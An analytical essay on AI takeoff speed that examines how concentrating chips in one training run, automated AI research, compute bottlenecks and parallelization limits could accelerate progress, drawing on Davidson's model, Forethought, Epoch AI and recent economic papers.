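If the developer goes back to ten runs, its year 2 model gets half the compute of the year 1 model. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the old one, compared with 15 times in an ordinary year. The developer needs a slow year like this before it can take another tenfold step, because it has to spread its chips across ten runs again before it can concentrate them. Someone who looked only at years 0 and 1 would see training compute growing fiftyfold a year and might wrongly conclude that takeoff had begun.

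### The share of chips in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's takeoff model treats the share of chips in the largest training run as a separate source of growth. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

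The model follows the effective compute of the largest training run in the world:

$$E = A \times H \times G \times w$$

where $A$ is the quality of algorithms, $H$ the FLOP that a dollar buys, $G$ the world's spending on AI compute and $w$ the fraction of that compute in the largest run. At each time step, the simulation calculates $E$ and the share of tasks AI can automate at that level. It then adds the automated work to research on algorithms and chips, and to the economy that pays for them, which determines $E$ at the next step.

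Davidson's best guess is that automating all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that going from 20% to all tasks might take two more improvements of that size. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a much smaller difference, of 10 to 100 times, but they don't account for the possibility that AI is far better suited to some tasks than others.

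On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold reallocation covers a quarter of the 10,000-fold gap. The fraction depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Effective compute needed to cross the gap | Covered by a factor of 2.5 | Covered by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 40% | 100% |
| 100 times | 20% | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 10% | 25% |
| 100 million times | 5% | 12.5% |

These figures assume that the run uses all its extra compute efficiently and has it from the start. If the true gap were only tenfold, one reallocation could take a developer from AI that automates a fifth of cognitive work to AI that automates all of it. Davidson thinks a gap below about a hundredfold fits poorly with how AI systems have improved with scale.

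He first estimates how long takeoff would take if AI didn't help with research. Effective compute initially grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by 0.4 once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. At those rates, crossing the gap takes about eight years, and a tenfold gain would save between 17 and 30 months. The full model includes AI's contribution to research as well as more obstacles, and with his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about five years. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median is 2.9 years, with a tenth below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

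Davidson's $w$ is a share of the world's chips, whereas the reallocation factor depends on one developer's chips, so comparing them requires an estimate of the world's total. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, projected about 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. OpenAI's R&D fleet of roughly 870,000 would have been about 5% of that, and the 250,000 or more that trained GPT-6 Astra about 1.4%. If OpenAI had moved its whole R&D fleet to that run, $w$ would have risen about 3.5-fold within a few days. In Davidson's model, a rise of that size takes a little over a year, because $w$ grows about threefold a year once investors and governments recognise AI's potential. Any further increase would have had to come from customers' chips, new purchases or other companies.

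Davidson finds that this kind of growth is central to takeoffs shorter than a year, where the gap is small and the largest run still has a lot of room to expand. But he notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that it "can only go on for so long". He separately gives about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around human-level AI, meaning more than ten years of progress at once. A jump from reallocation would be much smaller.

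An early gain also means AI can help with research sooner. Davidson guesses that AI able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and AI able to do 40% by about 1.8. If automation rises evenly with the logarithm of effective compute across the 10,000-fold gap, a tenfold gain takes a developer's AI from 20% to 40% of tasks and makes the developer's research almost 40% faster. The developer gets this speed-up earlier than ordinary growth would have brought it.

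#### Later versions

A forum writer updated Davidson's model after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. He used newer estimates that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, rather than the original's 2.5-fold or so, and assumed that AI could already do around 2.5% of AI research tasks. These changes moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030.

Under the updated estimates, a one-off gain also matters less, because ordinary growth catches up sooner. A tenfold increase takes two and a half years at the original rate but 11 months at the newer one. In the updated central scenario, algorithms become more than a million times as efficient in the two years around full automation, so a single tenfold gain from moving chips would hardly be noticeable.

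A more recent model does not include how chips are divided between runs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative baseline, this period lasts 18 months and each company uses half its compute for capability research. Gan assumes the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace.

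Halving the research share in Gan's model delays the end of takeoff from 18 months to 22.1. By the same formula, putting all compute into research would bring it forward to 14.4 months, but would leave none for serving customers or safety research. Moving chips from failed runs to a surviving one has no effect in the model, because only the total compute used for capability research matters. That seems to understate the effect of a single reallocation, but it is probably a fair description of the long-run average for a company that reallocates its chips all the time.

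### When the surviving model does the research

Reallocation could lead to lasting acceleration if the surviving model were good enough to do AI research. After the run ended, the developer could use the same chips to run copies of the model that could look for better algorithms.

The cluster that trained a model could run a great many copies of it. Running a model takes only about a third as much compute per token as training it, so a cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could run it at about 5 million tokens a second. That is enough for half a million copies at ten tokens a second each, though the real number would be lower because chips work less efficiently when they generate text. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, gives a similar estimate of hundreds of thousands of copies for the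 best models of the time and projects many millions within a few years.

The first model able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one second. In that case, as Forethought acknowledges, 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

Reallocation changes when the developer first has a model worth copying, but not how many chips it has to run these copies on. Whether the copies then make progress faster and faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

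Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

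In general, let $r$ be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Each doubling then takes

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and the number of chips stays fixed.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Progress in the first year |
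|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 10-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 40-fold |
| 1 | 1.0 | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | unlimited after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | unlimited after 3.4 months |

Physical limits would eventually stop progress, but even the slower cases include a period of fast growth before progress tapers off.

The best-studied estimate of $r$, for image recognition, is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It comes from years when researchers' supply of chips kept growing. After adjusting for fixed hardware, Forethought's best guess for all AI software is between 0.5 and 2, which covers every row of the table. The case for a self-feeding loop is therefore plausible but far from settled.

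### Too few chips for the experiments

Researchers at Epoch AI objected that extra AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. They used a standard formula from economics for combining two inputs. If both inputs matter equally at the start, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $Y$ is the pace of progress, $L$ the amount of research labour and $K$ the compute, all relative to today. The number $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is negative and compute stays fixed, then even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above $2^{-1/\rho}$. A study of American manufacturing implies a $\rho$ of about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to less than six times its present pace.

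Davidson answers in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The factory estimates come from adding more workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and think faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. Epoch AI's side could reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. But the biggest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips over the past decade, so the world has had enough chips for fewer experiments of that size. Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress has slowed as a result.

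He thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times the present pace, and at 0 there is no limit. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI research, once automated, could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. He calls these numbers very tentative. The direct evidence on $\rho$ is weak, since a 2025 attempt to estimate it for AI research was inconclusive.

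A commenter on Davidson's post criticises the formula itself. If only one slow researcher worked on AI, with today's chips, the same calculation would imply that billions of brilliant researchers could never go more than a few times faster than him, which is absurd. This happens because the formula treats labour and compute as balanced at whatever moment one starts from. That seems a good reason to distrust any precise limit, though it doesn't show that compute is plentiful.

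Under the same formula, giving the same researchers ten times the compute for experiments makes their progress 2.4 times as fast with a $\rho$ of −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast with a $\rho$ of 0. A developer with several failed runs might therefore gain more in the long run by giving the freed chips to its researchers than by putting them all into one model.

### Work that has to happen in order

Economic models of automated research usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't hold without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably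 several times over.

AI research has similar limits. Many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, just as each training step has to wait for the parameters from the last. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects AI researchers will be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share everything they write. Easier coordination could produce a large one-time gain, but there would still be a limit to how many could usefully work together.

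What happens after that depends on how fast the limit rises. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as in the simpler models. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, it happens later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is right. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

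Copies of the surviving model would probably all have the same blind spots, so half a million of them could be much less useful than half a million different researchers. The problem would be worse if the developer had abandoned its other methods, because it would have fewer kinds of model to choose from.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in chips or staff:

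$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If any of these terms is small, better AI improves AI research only slightly, and the acceleration dies out.

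They found that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made that research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9% since coding agents came into use, so the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. But they think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

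Even a loop that doesn't sustain itself can make a jump more valuable. Starting a larger model on ten times the chips was worth about 8.5 months of progress, or 12 points on the index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, that jump would make research about 2.8 times as productive. The advantage would gradually disappear as the ordinary trend caught up, but over the 8.5 months research would be about 1.75 times as productive on average. The developer would get roughly six extra months' worth of research, but less than six months of extra progress, because ideas get harder to find. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the 9% holds across all 12 points and that the developer puts the new model to work at once.

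If the return rises past 15% as models improve, a jump could carry a developer over that threshold early, and its takeoff would then start up to 8.5 months sooner. That lead could matter a great deal to competitors and to people preparing for takeoff, but the loop would have started later even without the reallocation.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training requires two procedures that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and even unlimited improvement to that procedure could at most double the overall efficiency. A developer could have a spurt like this if its surviving model was very good at speeding up code but poor at inventing new designs.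 To outsiders, the first few months might look like the start of a lasting takeoff.

### Ending training to run more experiments

In a forum discussion of whether chips or researchers limit AI progress, one participant guessed that companies use 63% of their compute for training, 33% for serving customers and 4% for experiments. If a company stopped training and gave that compute to experiments, they would get 67% of the total, about 17 times as much as before. If research speed grows with the square root of experiment compute, as in Gan's model, research would go about four times as fast. That would be a much bigger effect than a single model arriving some months early.

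The result depends almost entirely on the 4% share for experiments. Dean used the same figure for OpenAI in 2024, along with 40% for training, but called his breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast. He expected a leading company to use 35% for experiments and 20% for training by late 2027. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and all other R&D about 66%. The table shows what each split implies, in the same order, counting all of Epoch's "other R&D" as experiments.

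| Share for training | Share for experiments | Increase in compute for experiments | Increase in pace, with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 4% | 16.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 40% | 4% | 11 times | 3.3 times |
| 20% | 35% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 7% | 66% | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |

The last row probably understates the gain, because Epoch AI's 66% also covers synthetic data generation, large trial runs and abandoned models. The forum writer may have counted the trial runs and abandoned models as training. If these runs and models use a lot of compute, a company could free much more than 7% by ending all its large runs.

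The 16-fold figure therefore holds only if large runs take most of a company's compute and small experiments get very little. The spending estimates make the first condition doubtful. Even if both were true, the company couldn't pause training for long. Some discoveries, such as better ways of prompting a model or connecting it to tools, would improve its existing model, but most others would have no effect on its capabilities until it trained a new one.
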